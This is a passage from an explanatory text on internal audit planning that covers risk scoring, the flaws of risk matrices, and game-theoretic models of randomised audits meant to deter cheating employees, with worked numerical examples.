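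Marks lists signs of weak controls, including earlier control failures, inexperienced managers, changes to computer systems, concerns about supervision and a volatile business. MacLeod also considered the time since the last audit. Auditors can see most of these signs before an audit begins, which makes the method practical. Turning them into a percentage is much harder, and Marks admits the figures are less quantitative than they look. If the auditors were 85% confident in the customer credit controls instead of 90%, the adjusted figure would be 87.5 and customer credit would return to first place. An audit team could make its estimates less arbitrary by counting how often its past audits of similar, untested controls found a serious failure.

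The adjustment is a clear improvement on the recorded figure, but it can still send auditors to the wrong place. For the payment system, it gives:

€5,000 + 0.2 × €95,000 = €24,000

This is nearly five times the recorded figure but still less than the cold store's €30,000. The payment system would come first only if the doubt about its controls exceeded 26%. The cold store ranks higher because adjusted residual risk adds a loss the company already knows about to one that might be hidden. An audit of controls can only uncover the hidden part, which is €19,000 at the payment system and about €200 at the cold store. This makes no difference in Marks's example, because all three areas have the same recorded residual risk and only the possible hidden loss varies.

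A confidence of 80% can also mean that the auditors are 80% sure the payment controls work fully, or that they know the controls stop 80% of the losses they are supposed to stop. The adjusted residual risk is €24,000 either way. In the first case an audit could reveal a failure, but in the second the company already knows the weakness and should spend its money on better controls.

The rankings for the two units are:

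| Measure | Unit A: payment system | Unit B: cold store | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | €100,000 | €40,000 | A |
| Gap between inherent and recorded residual risk | €95,000 | €10,000 | A |
| Recorded residual risk | €5,000 | €30,000 | B |
| Residual risk adjusted for doubt | €24,000 | about €30,000 | B |
| Value of an audit before its cost | €15,200 | €160 | A |

### Controls rarely all fail at once

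Marks dislikes the term "inherent risk" because all the controls over a risk are highly unlikely to fail together. The more realistic danger is that one or more will fail, with a range of possible effects. Marks calls this "control risk", using the term more broadly than external auditors do.

The objection matters for the value of an audit. At the ice cream factory, the expected loss from Listeria would be €1 million a year without controls, and the register shows €20,000. Suppose the auditors see a 20% chance that the controls are defective. If "defective" meant that all the controls had failed, an audit would be worth:

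0.2 × 0.8 × (€1,000,000 − €20,000) = €156,800

But a drifting temperature probe would not switch off the whole pasteuriser, and the staff would still swab the machines. With the drifting probe the expected loss is €200,000, so the audit is worth:

0.2 × 0.8 × (€200,000 − €20,000) = €28,800

Assuming total failure overstates the value more than fivefold. Auditors who rank units by inherent risk or by the gap make this assumption for every unit, and they overstate the value most for units with many independent controls. They can correct for this by asking which failures are plausible and how much harm each would do, although this takes longer than subtracting one score from another.

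Even the lower figure justifies sending auditors to the factory. The company's late deliveries cost €60,000 every year, but managers already know about them. Adjusted for doubt, the Listeria risk is 0.8 × €20,000 + 0.2 × €200,000 = €56,000, just below the cost of the late deliveries. Here too, auditors who rank by adjusted residual risk would go to the known problem.

Inherent risk is also difficult to estimate. No one at the company has seen a year of production without pasteurisation, and people could reasonably disagree about whether "no controls" also means no temperature logs or trained staff. Managers have at least seen the factory run with its controls. This is a reason to treat inherent scores as rough, but not a reason to rely on recorded residual risk, which assumes that the controls work as designed when no one has observed that either.

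### A rule that depends on what auditors have tested

Most audit teams will not estimate probabilities for 30 units. *Risk in Sequence* (Natseuskaya, 2024), an article in the IIA's magazine *Internal Auditor*, offers a simpler rule. Auditors should rank a unit by residual risk if they have concluded that management's measures against the risk are effective, and by inherent risk if they have reached no conclusion. Natseuskaya also helped write the IIA's 2025 guide, but its general advice to direct work to the highest residual risk does not include this rule.

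In the article's example, a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 5 add up to an inherent score of 8. Good controls score 4, so the residual score is 8 − 4 = 4. The risk score then makes up 70% of the unit's total, and materiality, exposure to fraud, strategic importance and management's concerns make up the rest:

0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.3

If the auditors had reached no conclusion about the controls, they would use 8 instead of 4, and the total would be 6.1. An untested unit therefore scores almost twice as high as the same unit after a successful test.

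The rule gives the right answer for the ice cream company. The payment system's controls are untested, so it enters the ranking at its inherent risk of €100,000. Auditors have confirmed the cold store's figure, so the store enters at €30,000. The rule breaks the circularity because a control that managers record can't lower a unit's priority until auditors confirm that it works.

But the rule doesn't distinguish slight doubt from serious doubt. Suppose the company's payroll has an inherent risk of €60,000, a recorded residual risk of €5,000 and a 2% chance that its untested controls have failed. An audit is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × €55,000 = €880. A new process for checking food labels has an inherent risk of €50,000, a recorded residual risk of €10,000 and a 40% chance that its controls have failed, so an audit is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × €40,000 = €12,800. Natseuskaya's rule puts payroll first because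 payroll has the higher inherent risk.

It also overrates risks that no control reduces much. If rising cocoa prices could cost the company €100,000 a year, and its purchasing contracts reduce that to €95,000, cocoa would rank level with the payment system as long as the contracts were untested. But if the contracts gave no protection, the company would lose only another €5,000 a year. Griffiths's exemption for accepted risks would remove cocoa from the list if the board had decided to bear the loss.

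The rule also sets no expiry date for a successful test. Suppose auditors find the payment controls sound, but there is a 5% chance each year that the controls fail and nobody notices. After one year, another audit would be worth 0.05 × 0.8 × €95,000 = €3,800. After four years, the chance that the controls have failed is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, and another audit would be worth about €14,100. If an audit costs €10,000, it becomes worthwhile after just under three years. An audit of the cold store would never be worthwhile at that price. Even if the generator were certain to fail, this would add only €10,000 to the annual loss, and managers would fix it only 80% of the time, so the audit would be worth at most €8,000.

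This gives a better basis for setting audit intervals than residual risk does. Auditors should return sooner where controls deteriorate quickly and where a lot depends on them. A review by someone else can lengthen the interval, but only if it actually tests the controls. *A common misunderstanding*, guidance from the international accountancy body ACCA, tells auditors to consider how far they can rely on other assurance and then choose the audits most likely to add value and insight. If the compliance team's recent review of the payment system reduces the auditors' doubt from 20% to 5%, the value of an audit falls from €15,200 to €3,800, which is less than it costs.

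### Reasons to audit a known problem

Guidance published by IIA Belgium calls auditing known areas of concern "a common trap". Such audits are easy to do but add little, because managers and specialists are already responsible for fixing the problem. Marks similarly doubts that an audit adds enough value when a strong project is already addressing the risk.

Auditors still have reason to check a problem that managers say they have fixed, because the problem may remain and each reported repair creates a new untested control. Suppose managers replace the cold store's compressor and lower its recorded risk from €30,000 to €10,000. If there is a 30% chance that the repair has made no difference, checking it is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × €20,000 = €4,800. That would not pay for a full audit at €10,000, but it would pay for a two-day follow-up. This is consistent with the value-of-information account, because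 auditors do not yet know whether the repair worked.

A board may also need an independent account of a risk that managers know well, because managers can understate a loss when they ask the board to accept it, or leave out a cheap way to reduce it. An audit is valuable if it might lead the board to pay for a repair or stop the activity. This reason for an audit does not apply in the cold store example, because auditors have already confirmed the figure and the board has made its decision. It would apply if the board had relied only on the managers' estimate.

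Separating assurance from advice resolves some of the disagreement. The IIA's statement about the highest residual risk covers both. Griffiths would have auditors advise managers where residual risk exceeds the board's appetite, because the board already knows that the controls there are insufficient. A map in SIGMA's slides similarly separates risks that need stronger mitigation from risks where the board needs assurance that the organisation is prepared. Residual risk is a poor guide to which untested controls auditors should check, but a reasonable guide to where managers need help improving controls, provided that the help can reduce the risk at a sensible cost.

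The simple formula also leaves out some benefits of finding that controls work. The board may be willing to expand an activity once it has reliable evidence that its risks are under control. Auditors may discover that two expensive controls do the same job, and the company can drop one. Griffiths and the older IIA guidance both count finding excessive controls as a benefit of auditing. A company that spends €12,000 a year on a duplicate invoice check would save more by dropping it than the payment audit costs, even though there was no failure to fix.

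Audits can also deter carelessness and fraud, because people may behave better if they expect a visit. The formula counts only what auditors find, so it undervalues audits that deter failures. To include deterrence, auditors have to estimate how much behaviour would worsen if they stayed away, which they can't learn from a unit's residual risk score. They also need inspection data to find out whether targeting avoidable losses works better in practice than targeting high risks.

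## How scoring scales treat rare and severe risks

Inherent risk, residual risk and the value of an audit all depend on a probability and a loss. Auditors often can't put a figure on either, so they score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. These scores can rank rare catastrophes incorrectly against other risks, even when the auditors have judged each risk correctly.

### A catastrophe that scores below a delay

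Suppose that each year a company has a 1% chance of selling a defective product that costs it $2 billion, and a 60% chance of supply delays that cost it $7 million. The expected annual losses are $20 million for the defect and $4.2 million for the delays.

On the IIA's impact scale, the defect scores 5 and the delays score 3. The likelihood scale has only verbal labels, so we assume that a 1% chance counts as "very low" (a score of 1) and a 60% chance as "high" (a score of 4).

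| Method | Product defect | Supply delays | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $20 million | $4.2 million | Defect |
| Likelihood + impact | 1 + 5 = 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Delays |
| Likelihood × impact | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Delays |
| Likelihood + 2 × impact | 1 + 10 = 11 | 4 + 6 = 10 | Defect |

The IIA adds the likelihood and impact scores in its example, but notes that impact should generally count for more. Doubling the weight of impact corrects the order here. If auditors multiply the scores instead, doubling impact doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged.

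No weighting can distinguish between the sizes of losses that get the same impact score. The top band starts at $25 million, so losses of $26 million and $26 billion both score 5. If each has a 1% chance of happening, their expected losses are $260,000 and $260 million, but both total 11 when the impact score is doubled. Doubling impact also ranks the $26 million loss above the supply delays, whose expected loss is 16 times larger. The IIA's operational criteria have the same problem, since a 5 covers the shutdown of either one business unit or the whole organisation. There is no criterion for deaths or injuries, which count only through their legal, operational and financial effects.

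Scores from 1 to 5 form an ordinal scale, so they show which of two things is greater but not by how much. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that adding or multiplying such scores has no defined meaning, because the numbers are only labels. Multiplying them can look valid because "high" and "moderate" are written as 4 and 3.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

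Many organisations plot their scores on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for low priority, yellow for medium and red for high. In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating, as with the $26 million and $26 billion losses.

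Matrices can also reverse the order of two risks. Krisper repeats Cox's example, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another spills ten pounds once a week. Both are frequent, but the matrix rates the small spills medium and the ten-pound spill high. Here the matrix ranks the more severe event too high, so matrices do not always underrate severity.

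Cox's most serious finding concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. For these, a matrix can do worse than chance. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a matrix of four cells. A hazard is low risk if its frequency and severity are both low, medium if one of them is high, and high if both are. Let both run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between low and high at 0.5, and suppose that every hazard follows the rule:

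frequency = 0.75 − severity

A hazard with a severity of 0.375 also has a frequency of 0.375. Both are low, so the matrix rates the hazard low, and its risk is 0.375 × 0.375 ≈ 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15, so the matrix rates it medium, but its risk is only 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Every medium hazard on this line has a smaller risk than every low one. Someone who used the matrix to choose between a medium and a low hazard would therefore always choose wrongly, while tossing a coin would give the right choice half the time.

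A negative relationship between likelihood and severity is common, although the straight line is artificial. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that organisations work hardest to prevent their most serious accidents, which makes those accidents rarer. Auditors who score residual risk should therefore expect many of their worst hazards to have low likelihoods.

Cox also worked out how to colour a matrix so that it avoids the grossest errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, goes through the three requirements:

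- Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A rise in both likelihood and impact must not lead from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Cells that cover the same levels of risk must share a colour, at least at the red and green extremes.

Together these requirements imply that the row for the lowest likelihood must be green, whatever the impact. That row extends down to a probability of zero, so each of its cells includes some negligible risks. A red cell there would rank those negligible risks above larger risks in green cells, and the other requirements rule out yellow.

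A matrix that meets Cox's requirements therefore gives its lowest priority to every catastrophe in the bottom likelihood band. This is reasonable if losses have a known maximum, as they do in his proof, because a small enough probability then guarantees a small expected loss. But the IIA's top impact band has no upper limit. The cell for very low likelihood and catastrophic impact includes expected losses of both $260,000 and $260 million, which are too far apart for one colour to suit both.

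### Tests on infections and oil wells

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They took the frequencies from Canadian reports for 1987 to 1996 and judged the severities themselves. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category. Errors appeared only when the researchers added invented hazards that fitted the same trend. The matrix rated two of these, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, as medium, but rated a common virus with a calculated risk of 10 as low. The researchers concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical effect in this case.

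Twelve infections are too few to show how often matrices fail, but range compression was obvious even in this small set. Risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. If auditors drop every unit they rate low, as the IIA allows, they could unknowingly drop one with a thousand times the risk of another.

The design of the scale can affect how risks rank as much as the hazards themselves do. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) reanalysed a published example about an oil well that might lose drilling fluid, become hard to control, or blow out. The matrix has six bands on each axis. Some analysts score the worst band 6 and treat the highest product of the two scores as most urgent, while others score the worst band 1 and treat the lowest product as most urgent. The expected losses below use the paper's midpoints for each range of losses.

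| Outcome | Chance × loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% × $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (ranked 1st) | 2 × 3 = 6 (ranked 2nd) |
| Well-control problem | 10% × $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (ranked 2nd) | 4 × 2 = 8 (ranked 3rd) |
| Blowout | 5% × $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (ranked 3rd) | 5 × 1 = 5 (ranked 1st) |

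The blowout has the largest expected loss but ranks last on the more common scale. Reversing the numbering moves it to first, although the risk is the same. The $50 million is an assumed midpoint, because the top band includes every loss above $20 million. The paper notes that a disaster costing $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout, would get the same score.

Small changes to the bands also alter the ranking. Thomas and colleagues tried likelihood bands in which each upper limit is a fixed multiple of the one below. The blowout ties for first place when the multiple is 2.2 but drops to last when it is 2.25, because its 5% chance then falls in a lower band.

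Verbal labels are also defined inconsistently. Among the 30 oil-industry papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, one defined "frequent" as more than once a year and another as more than once in ten years. People may also avoid the ends of a scale. In the six papers with enough data, 83% of likelihood scores and 52% of impact scores fell in the middle of the range. If ratings were spread evenly across a five-point scale, 60% would fall in the middle three scores, so only the likelihood figure suggests avoidance. Even then, some of those hazards may really have been of middling likelihood.

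### Totals that hide one extreme risk

Adding up a unit's scores lets several harmless risks conceal a disastrous one. In the IIA's specific risk example, suppose one of a unit's eight risks scores 5 for both likelihood and impact, and the other seven score 1 for both:

total = (5 + 5) + 7 × (1 + 1) = 24

That total gives the unit the lowest rating, even though it faces a very likely catastrophe. The unit would reach the 60 points that count as extreme only if its other seven risks also averaged more than 7 out of 10.

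The risk factor example has the same weakness. If a unit scores 5 for loss or material exposure and 1 for everything else, the impact subtotal is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 and the likelihood subtotal is 1. The total is 4, which is low.

This also happens in the IIA's hypothetical example. Unit 2 has a low residual level, although one of its risks has a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5. Auditors may therefore never visit the unit, even though its controls may be the reason the catastrophe is unlikely.

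Auditors can avoid this by recording each unit's highest single risk score beside its total and adding the unit to the plan if either score is high enough. The highest score should not replace the total, because many moderate problems in one unit can also justify an audit.

### When expected loss is a poor guide

So far, expected loss has been the standard for checking the scores. It works well for risks an organisation can absorb, because good and bad years roughly balance out, but it can mislead when a single loss could end the organisation.

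Suppose a company has $500 million of capital, the money it could lose before becoming insolvent. Each year it faces a 50% chance of losing $4 million and a 1-in-500 chance of losing $1 billion. Both risks have an expected loss of $2 million a year. The company could absorb a $4 million loss every other year indefinitely, but the $1 billion loss would bankrupt it. Over 20 years, the chance of bankruptcy from that risk is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%.

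An average can rise even when ruin is likely, because a few very good outcomes can outweigh many complete failures. Suppose a business has a 5% chance of going bankrupt each year and grows by 10% in each year it survives. Its expected value grows by 0.95 × 1.10 − 1 = 4.5% a year and reaches about nine times the original after 50 years, but its chance of surviving that long is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

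A company's own figures may also leave out part of the harm. The company with $500 million of capital can lose at most that amount, so the rest of a $1 billion loss falls on lenders, customers or injured people. If its auditors count only losses to the company, they will record an expected loss of $1 million instead of $2 million, and they would leave out an even larger share of the harm from a worse disaster.

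Irreversible harm is a problem even when the organisation survives. An ice cream company can replace a spoiled batch, but it can't undo a death from Listeria. Putting a monetary value on a death lets auditors compare it with other losses, but it doesn't make the death reversible. Managers can repair reversible harm and learn from the control failure that caused it, so finding a failure beforehand matters more when the harm would be irreversible.

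Probability still matters, because an organisation that ignored it could spend its whole audit budget on extremely unlikely disasters. A board can instead set a separate limit on the chance of ruin, for example by requiring that the yearly chance of losing more than $500 million stay below 1 in 1,000. The 1-in-500 risk breaks that limit whatever its expected loss. Krisper recommends a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than each given amount. For the multinational with the defective product and the supply delays, if the two risks are independent, the chance of losing more than $5 million in a year is about 60% and the chance of losing more than $1 billion is 1%. The curve shows the board both figures instead of averaging them. Their accuracy depends on the underlying probability estimates, which are hardest to make for rare events.

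### The case for keeping the scores

Scores are quick to use and encourage discussion. Vatanpour and colleagues oppose abandoning matrices because building one can prompt staff to discuss what might go wrong and how well prepared they are. They want the results to inform decisions without determining them. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented the criticisms at an industry conference, practitioners replied that matrices were good communication tools. Bratvold answered that matrices lead people to have "the wrong conversation". Even so, he accepts in his paper with Thomas and Bickel that a matrix may be better than doing nothing.

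These benefits come from the discussion, which people can have without adding up the scores. According to that paper, no published study was known to show that matrices improve risk management decisions. The mathematical criticisms also don't show how often auditors who use scores choose the wrong units. A planner who needs the top ten units out of 30 can tolerate many small errors in the order. The danger is greater when auditors use scores to exclude units. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, describes the matrix as a screening tool that can help decide which issues need no further consideration for now. Such screening could exclude a rare catastrophe with a low score.

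Defenders of scoring scales also argue that organisations often lack the data for anything better. They often do lack the data for precise estimates, but a probability range requires no more data than a score. An auditor who gives a risk a likelihood score of 1 has already judged how probable it is. Writing "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50" instead shows the board how uncertain the auditor is.

### Repairing the scales

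The simplest fix is to use logarithmic bands, in which each step multiplies the probability or loss by the same factor. For example, a likelihood of 10% or more could score 5, and 1% to 10% could score 4, with one point less for each further tenfold drop. A loss of $1 million to $10 million could score 2, with one point more for each tenfold increase and no maximum. Adding the two scores is then roughly equivalent to multiplying probability by loss, because the scores are rough logarithms.

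| Risk | Likelihood + impact | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing $26 billion | 4 + 6 = 10 | $260 million |
| 1% chance of losing $2 billion | 4 + 5 = 9 | $20 million |
| 60% chance of losing $7 million | 5 + 2 = 7 | $4.2 million |
| 1% chance of losing $26 million | 4 + 3 = 7 | $260,000 |

The scale now separates the $26 million loss from the $26 billion loss and ranks the product defect above the supply delays. It is still coarse, as the tie at 7 shows. Two risks with the same total can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss, and the ranking of two risks is certain to be right only if their totals differ by at least two points.

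Readers may also not realise that each level on the scale is a multiple of the one before. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments on this, with 2,699 people in total. The experiments used the likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register, where each band is five times as likely as the one before. In the second experiment, some participants saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The larger labels raised the average score on questions comparing flood risks from 7.61 to 10.39 out of 18. The participants were members of the public, and auditors may need less help, but changing the labels takes little effort. Auditors should still add the underlying scores from 1 to 5, because the larger labels are only for reading.

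Another fix is to give catastrophic risks a minimum rating. In the military matrix that Krisper reproduces, a catastrophic hazard never rates below medium, however improbable it is. This breaks Cox's colouring rule, but that is sensible when the top impact band has no upper limit. A minimum rating only helps if few risks qualify for it, however. Four of the six units in the IIA's example contain at least one risk with an impact of 5, so automatically rating such units high would put two-thirds of all units at the top. The organisation would have to reserve the top impact band for losses that threaten its survival or cause irreversible harm, rather than starting it at $25 million.

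Extreme risks can go on a separate list so that they don't have to be ranked against risks such as late deliveries. The board could reserve two of ten yearly audits for this list, and the auditors could give priority to the controls that prevent the most harm and have gone longest without an independent test. No formula gives the right number of reserved audits, so the board has to decide how much everyday assurance to give up. Someone also has to decide which risks belong on the list. Managers who rate their own risks have a reason to score a risk 4 instead of 5 if they know that a 5 guarantees an audit.

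## Mathematical models of audits that the audited party can predict

People who pad invoices, falsify records or skip safety checks can react to the audit plan, just as managers do when they lower a risk score to avoid an audit. They can often guess the plan's rules without seeing it. If the ice cream company never audits low-rated units, an employee in one of them can pad invoices without worrying about auditors. A low rating that was right when auditors gave it may then become wrong because they acted on it. Even a high-rated factory has a period when cheating is safe, since auditors who came in March will probably stay away for a year.

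A predictable ranking does no harm when failures are accidental. A temperature probe, for example, drifts at the same rate whether or not auditors are due. Neglect can depend on the audit plan, because a technician who expects no visit may stop calibrating the probe.

### The audit game

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, model auditing as a game between a defender and an adversary. In their main example, the defender is a hospital and the adversary is an employee who might look at patients' records without a good reason. The defender has several targets to protect but can audit only one, so it gives each target a probability of an audit. It also sets a penalty. The adversary then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. If p is the probability of an audit, that payoff is:

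p × (payoff if audited − penalty) + (1 − p) × payoff if not audited

Penalties also reduce the defender's payoff in the model. A hospital that punishes harshly creates a fearful workplace, and this lowers its payoff even if it never catches anyone. The model also assumes that violations the auditors miss come out later, for instance through a journalist, and harm the hospital more than those it finds itself.

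The defender moves first and commits to a probability of auditing each target. The adversary learns these probabilities, but not which target the auditors will pick, before responding. The defender's best strategy, together with the adversary's response, is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. This order of moves suits auditing because employees can watch what auditors do over the years. Blocki and colleagues compare this setup to cryptography, where a system should remain secure even if everyone knows how it works.

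For each target, the defender works out which probabilities and penalty would serve it best if the adversary attacked there, then picks the best of these strategies. If the defender can't prevent every violation, it can still steer the adversary towards a less damaging one.

Because a single audit is unrealistic, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several auditors, each of whom can examine only some targets. A manager may audit only direct reports, for example, and a privacy specialist may not be able to audit the accounts. These limits restrict the audit probabilities the defender can choose. If a company has three software systems and only one auditor who understands software, the audit probabilities for the three systems can add up to at most 100%, however many accountants are free. In this version of the game, the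 defender can also set a different penalty for each target.

### Two units and one audit

Suppose a manager could cheat in unit H and gain 10, or in unit L and gain 4. The company has time for one audit. If the auditors visit the unit where the manager cheated, the manager loses the gain and pays a penalty of 10. An honest manager gets 0.

Auditors who follow a ranking always go to H, so the manager cheats in L and keeps the 4. Now suppose they choose H with probability p and L otherwise. The manager's expected payoffs are:

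cheating in H = 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p

cheating in L = 4 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 14p − 10

The two payoffs are equal, at about −1.76, when p = 10/17 (about 0.59). The manager therefore stays honest, and the same single audit now protects both units.

With a penalty of only 2, the payoffs from cheating are 10 − 12p in H and 6p − 2 in L. They are equal at p = 2/3, where cheating still has a payoff of 2 in either unit. No other value of p deters cheating better, because auditing one unit more often makes cheating in the other more attractive.

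| Audit strategy | H, penalty 10 | L, penalty 10 | H, penalty 2 | L, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always audit H | −10 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Audit H with probability 10/17 | −1.76 | −1.76 | 2.94 | 1.53 |
| Audit H with probability 2/3 | −3.33 | −0.67 | 2 | 2 |

In general, cheating stops paying in a unit when the probability of an audit reaches:

gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

With a penalty of 10, the required probability is 50% for H and 29% for L, which leaves 21% to spare. One audit can cover both units only if the penalty is at least √(10 × 4), or about 6.3, because below that the two required probabilities add up to more than 100%.

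The formula includes the cheater's gain but not the company's loss. A shift manager who skips the Listeria swabs may save an hour's work while exposing the company to a €10 million recall. The audit probability needed to deter the manager depends on how much the manager values that hour. An audit plan that ranks risks by the company's losses is therefore not designed for deterrence, although those losses matter when the company chooses which violations to prevent.

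The model sometimes gives a unit no chance of an audit. Suppose cheating in a third unit gains 1. If the penalty is 10, that unit needs an audit probability of 9%, and the three units together need 88%, which one audit can provide. If the penalty is 2, the manager can already expect 2 from cheating in H or L and would never choose the third unit, so auditing it would deter nothing. Blocki and colleagues prove this in general for their 2013 game. The best strategy does not audit a target if the adversary would gain less from attacking it unaudited than they can expect from the target they do attack. But the proof assumes one adversary who can reach every target, so it does not cover an employee who works only in the third unit and would cheat there if it were never audited.

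### Random order in a hospital's audit queue

*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar game to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where software raised more than 30,000 alerts about access to patients' records on a typical workday, far more than the privacy staff could check. The staff could rank the alert types by how harmful a violation would be, but Yan and colleagues argue that a snooping employee could then choose a type of access near the bottom of the list. Their method puts the alert types in a random order, using probabilities it calculates, and limits the time spent on each type.

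In a small invented example, the auditors could check two alerts out of an average of 19, spread over four types. Under the best policy, they checked an alert of the type most profitable to violators 64% of the time and one of the least profitable type 38% of the time, and every type had some chance of being checked.

The method also beat simpler strategies on the hospital's real access logs and on 1,000 credit applications. But the violators were simulated, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the gains and penalties ad hoc. The tests therefore show that the method works against people who behave as the model assumes.

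### When auditors should concentrate

Audits can fail to deter anyone if they are spread too thinly. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, imagine taxpayers who can each gain $100 from a false claim and face a penalty of $1,000. If the tax authority audits everyone with a probability of 6%, the expected penalty is $60, so everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit only people whose names begin with A to M, with a probability of 12%, their expected penalty rises to $120, so they stop cheating while the other half continue.

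The same is true in the two-unit example if each unit has its own manager and neither manager can move. With a penalty of 2, auditing H with probability 2/3 deters neither manager. Raising the probability to 5/6 deters the manager in H, and the manager in L cheats in both cases.

Lando and Shavell's argument requires that people know where the audits will be and can't easily avoid them. Taxpayers are unlikely to change their names to avoid an audit, but drivers can avoid a checkpoint by taking another road. Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston report in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* that, in a field experiment in India, rotating sobriety checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17%, while checkpoints fixed at the best location had no significant effect. Concentrating audits on one half of the population also has no advantage if the authority can hire more auditors at a constant cost,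 because the level of auditing that is worthwhile for one half is then worthwhile for the other.

Auditors can choose at random where to concentrate their effort. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) argue in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that occasional, random periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and they find support for the theory in Belgian data on speeding. A company could similarly pick one division at random each year, announce the choice and audit that division heavily.

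### Committing to a policy or relying on judgement

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model many people who each report something about themselves to an agency, such as applicants for a benefit who state their assets. The agency commits to an audit probability for each possible claim. If several patterns of behaviour are then equally rational for the applicants, the paper assumes the one worst for the agency.

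In the paper's example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the larger payment is 4. If the agency audits large claims with probability p, a false one is worth 2 − 4p, while an honest small claim is worth 1. Applicants who qualify for the smaller payment therefore lie if p is below 25% and are honest if it is above 25%. At exactly 25%, lying and honesty pay the same, and the agency has to assume that people will lie, so it should audit slightly more than 25% of large claims. It never needs to audit small claims, because nobody gains by falsely making one.

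Das and colleagues show that near-optimal policies have this form more generally. These policies leave some low claims unaudited and audit the others with probabilities that keep any false claim from being much more attractive than the rest. When the agency can buy as many audits as it wants at a fixed price, adjusting the probabilities after seeing the claims does not improve the result. This holds if penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments and no single applicant noticeably changes the overall pattern of claims.

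A fixed number of audits can suddenly stop deterring fraud. Suppose there are 250 audits for 1,000 applicants, 500 of whom are entitled to a larger payment. If only those 500 claim it, each claimant has a 50% chance of being audited. If all 1,000 claim it, the chance falls to 25%. Each additional false claim lowers the risk for everyone else who lies, so an audit team that can deter isolated fraud may be too small once fraud is common.

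Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, ask when it is better to commit to a level of checking in advance. They compare two ways of overseeing American accounting firms. Firms reviewed one another's work until a 2002 law gave a public inspectorate oversight of public companies' audits. In the model, a firm decides how much effort to put into an audit, and less effort makes it more likely to approve a bad investment project. Someone acting for investors then checks the firm's approvals. Under professional judgement, this person receives a private signal about the project before deciding how thoroughly to check. Under commitment, the person fixes the level of checking in advance and receives no signal.

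Letting the checker use judgement is better than committing to a plan in advance only if the checker's signal is informative enough. Without a good signal, the checker finds an approval reassuring and thinks a thorough check would waste money. The firm anticipates this and puts in less effort. Commitment prevents this because the checker can't change the plan later.

The table below gives solutions to the model's equations for one illustrative case. In this case, the investors' loss is 0.8 times the cost parameter for checking, the firm's penalty is 0.8 times the cost parameter for effort, and half of all projects are bad.

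| Policy | Chance that the firm spots a bad project | Chance that a check exposes a wrong approval | Chance that a bad project gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement with a useless signal | 15% | 37% | 54% |
| Commitment | 19% | 48% | 42% |
| Judgement with a perfect signal | 32% | 80% | 14% |

Committing in advance becomes relatively more attractive as checks become more expensive, because a checker who decides afterwards is then more reluctant to pay for one. It also becomes more attractive when firms respond more strongly to the threat of a penalty.

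For internal audit, this suggests using judgement where auditors have good leads, such as a tip-off or suspicious payment data, and committing in advance where they have none. A chief audit executive who decides month by month can always find a reason to skip a unit that looks fine. Gao and colleagues compare relying only on judgement with relying only on advance commitments to isolate the effect of each, but an audit plan can set aside hours for both. Their model also covers neglect, since the firm does not lie but works less when it expects fewer checks.

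### How far the assumptions hold

Auditors rarely know what a cheater would gain, but the mixed strategy still works when their estimates are well off. With a penalty of 10 and audit probabilities of 10/17 for H and 7/17 for L, cheating is unprofitable as long as the true gain is below about 14.3 in H and 7 in L. The assumed gains were 10 and 4. Always auditing H fails even when the auditors know both gains exactly.

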